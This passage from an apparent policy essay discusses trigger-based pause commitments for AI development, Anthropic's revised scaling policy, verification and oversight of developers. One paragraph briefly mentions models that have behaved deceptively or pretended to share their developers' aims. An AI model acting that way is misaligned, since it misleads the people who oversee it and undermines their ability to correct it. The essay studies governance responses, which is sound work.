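The government first has to choose which sign to act on. Karnofsky's example is a model that could give a malicious person without expert training a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A sign could also concern the race itself, such as a widening gap between American and Chinese models. It has to appear early enough to leave time for a response. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI hacking ability doubles about every five months. If defenders need ten months to prepare, the policy has to take effect when models reach a quarter of the dangerous level.

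Measuring the sign is difficult. Nobody can run the most direct test of Karnofsky's example, because it would mean having volunteers make a real weapon. Researchers can instead give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, which is slow, or question the model, which is quick but less informative. A model that does badly may also do better with different instructions or tools.

False alarms matter too. Suppose 5 per cent of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of those but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. Only about a third of the flagged models would then be dangerous. If a second, independent and equally accurate test also flagged a model, the chance that it was dangerous would rise to 81 per cent. But if a government acted only when both tests flagged a model, it would miss 19 per cent of the dangerous models instead of 10 per cent.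 It could avoid most of the problem of missed models by requiring stronger security and more testing after one alarm, and stopping development only after two.

A rule should specify who decides, which work has to stop, and what evidence would allow it to restart. If it requires only "appropriate action", officials will face the same lobbying and disagreement as before. The required response also can't be too drastic, because officials will be reluctant to confirm a warning sign if doing so automatically shuts down a whole industry.

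Finally, someone has to keep the promise even when doing so becomes expensive. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long. He thought outside auditors and regulation would eventually be necessary, and that regulation might be possible in about two years, but by then the best-known voluntary commitment was gone.

### What happened to Anthropic's pledge to pause?

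In September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It removed this promise on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the promise always contained an escape clause. The original clause applied only in an extreme emergency. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to reach the same level of capability.

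Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change with the logic of a race. If one developer paused and the others carried on, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. The company now promises to delay development in two situations:

- It has a significant lead in building a highly capable model, and it needs time to show that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
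- All the competitors that have or will soon have such models can make a strong case that they are safe, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards.

That leaves out a close race against a careless competitor, where a promise to pause would be hardest to keep and cutting corners is most tempting.

The warning signs had also proved hard to interpret. In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) says its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

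A similar problem arose with automated research. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said its latest model had not crossed the existing threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, the company replaced that threshold and a higher one with a single test of whether a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–24 rate, into one. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but it raised the threshold just as the company's models were approaching it.

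A company that judges its own models has a reason to hide that one has crossed a threshold. Suppose the company loses 10 units of value if it admits this, and 30 if it hides it and outsiders find out. It then does better by hiding it if the chance of discovery is below one in three. Williams and Freund think it is better to drop a commitment openly than to keep one that the company would not honour. They also warn that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own commitments.

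Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and remained free to pause if it chose. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the November 2026 training delay a proactive step and not a response to a particular risk, so the company was not following a trigger policy. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* reports that the company's shares rose on the news. This is some evidence that investors will tolerate a short delay, but they might react differently if a competitor used a longer one to overtake the company.

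For governments, the episode suggests that a trigger policy should bind all the developers in a country, and that someone other than the developers should decide whether a sign has appeared. The policy also needs a firm legal basis. The Biden administration's proposed reporting rule depended on a presidential order that Trump revoked, and the government never completed the rule. A law would be harder to pass than an order and harder to undo, though it still would not bind developers in China.

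### The case for restricting now

Some critics think the time for conditional promises has passed. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists signs that people in 2020 would have chosen as reasons to pause AI development, such as a model that behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have now done or nearly done everything on the list, and development has continued. The essay concludes that companies should pause.

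A warning sign chosen in 2020 could have been a poor one, since a model can deceive its testers without being able to do much damage. But people can always find a reason to dismiss the latest sign, and Anthropic's change of threshold shows how easily this can happen. A government that wants its commitment to be credible should publish the sign and its planned response in advance, and be required to explain any later change publicly.

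*There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* proposes a treaty that would take effect when AI systems showed agreed danger signs. One objection is that this means racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop. Setting an early trigger helps only if governments know roughly when AI systems will become uncontrollable. If the next generation of models might already be uncontrollable, the treaty would have to take effect now.

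With the invented scores and a 10 per cent chance of lasting advantage, the chance of catastrophe must exceed about 62 per cent for restricting now to have a higher expected value than preparing. If preparation comes too late, the threshold falls to 37 per cent. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is could therefore disagree about restriction because one of them doubts that the government can prepare in time.

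Winter and Bullock reply that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger, because authoritarian states would continue their research. They also argue that strict limits have no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want them should support preparation in the meantime. That is partly reasonable, because strict limits would also need testers, inspectors and ways to detect cheating. But a legislature might pass a modest reporting law and then consider the problem solved. Writing a trigger into the same law would make that less likely.

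### Will governments misuse new powers, or keep them?

Critics on the other side worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their plan for this reason. They cite a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which they think the government abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They also acknowledge that a government might need to take the same kinds of action quickly in a real emergency.

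Winter and Bullock propose that the government build up powers that help it understand AI but do not let it give orders to companies, and that it rely on elected politicians for oversight. A good testing laboratory is much harder to abuse than a power to shut companies down. But oversight by the White House offers little protection if the White House itself is abusing the power, so courts and the legislature matter more. Winter and Bullock also suggest that officials use only AI systems that have refused illegal orders in tests.

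New powers can also outlast their purpose. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it is unlikely to find time to repeal an outdated rule. With an expiry date, a power to halt development would end after, say, two years unless Congress renewed it. Expiry dates work less well for agreements with rivals. If both sides know when an agreement will end, neither can threaten to punish cheating in its final months, and each has a reason to start racing before the other does. Agreements should therefore continue until one side gives notice, with enough time for the other to respond.

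### In what order should governments act?

Monitoring, talks and investment each depend partly on the others. Officials need money and staff before they can monitor developers, and information from developers before they can warn another government about an incident. Talks with Beijing help engineers learn what it would accept as proof, so that they do not spend years on a device it would never allow into a data centre.

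| When | What to do | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Hire testers, require incident reports, protect whistleblowers, and start recording chips and researching verification | Reliable information about developers at home |
| As soon as staff are in place | Make the incident channel work, and compare danger signs and testing methods with the rival | A shared idea of what would justify action |
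| When both sides accept the tests | Announce matching trigger policies | Restraint that does not depend on one side acting alone |
| When inspectors can check compliance | Negotiate binding limits on the pace of development | A slowdown that can outlast the leader's advantage |

Governments should start work on the slowest steps first. Harack and colleagues thought five years of serious effort could make it possible to verify what data centres compute. If that effort began in January 2027, it would finish in early 2032, after several of the dates that forecasters give for highly capable AI. If governments need an agreement sooner, Fist and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies will have to do much of the checking. Governments could also plan now for the cruder method of switching off chips that inspectors cannot monitor.

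The leading country can impose controls on a rival and short delays at home without waiting for an agreement, but it should decide early which controls it would relax and what it would want in return. Otherwise the rival may conclude that the controls are permanent and that it has nothing to gain from restraint.

Smaller states can act without waiting for the United States or China. Fist and colleagues point out that American and Chinese developers use large amounts of computing power in other countries. The White House says the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced American chips in Thailand. A country that hosts such data centres could require their owners to record who rents the chips and to report very large training runs. Countries with testing institutes can agree on common methods, and Britain is well placed to help because its institute has about ten times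 CAISI's funding. The EU could extend its whistleblower protection, which generally covers only reports of lawbreaking, to reports of dangers that are still legal.
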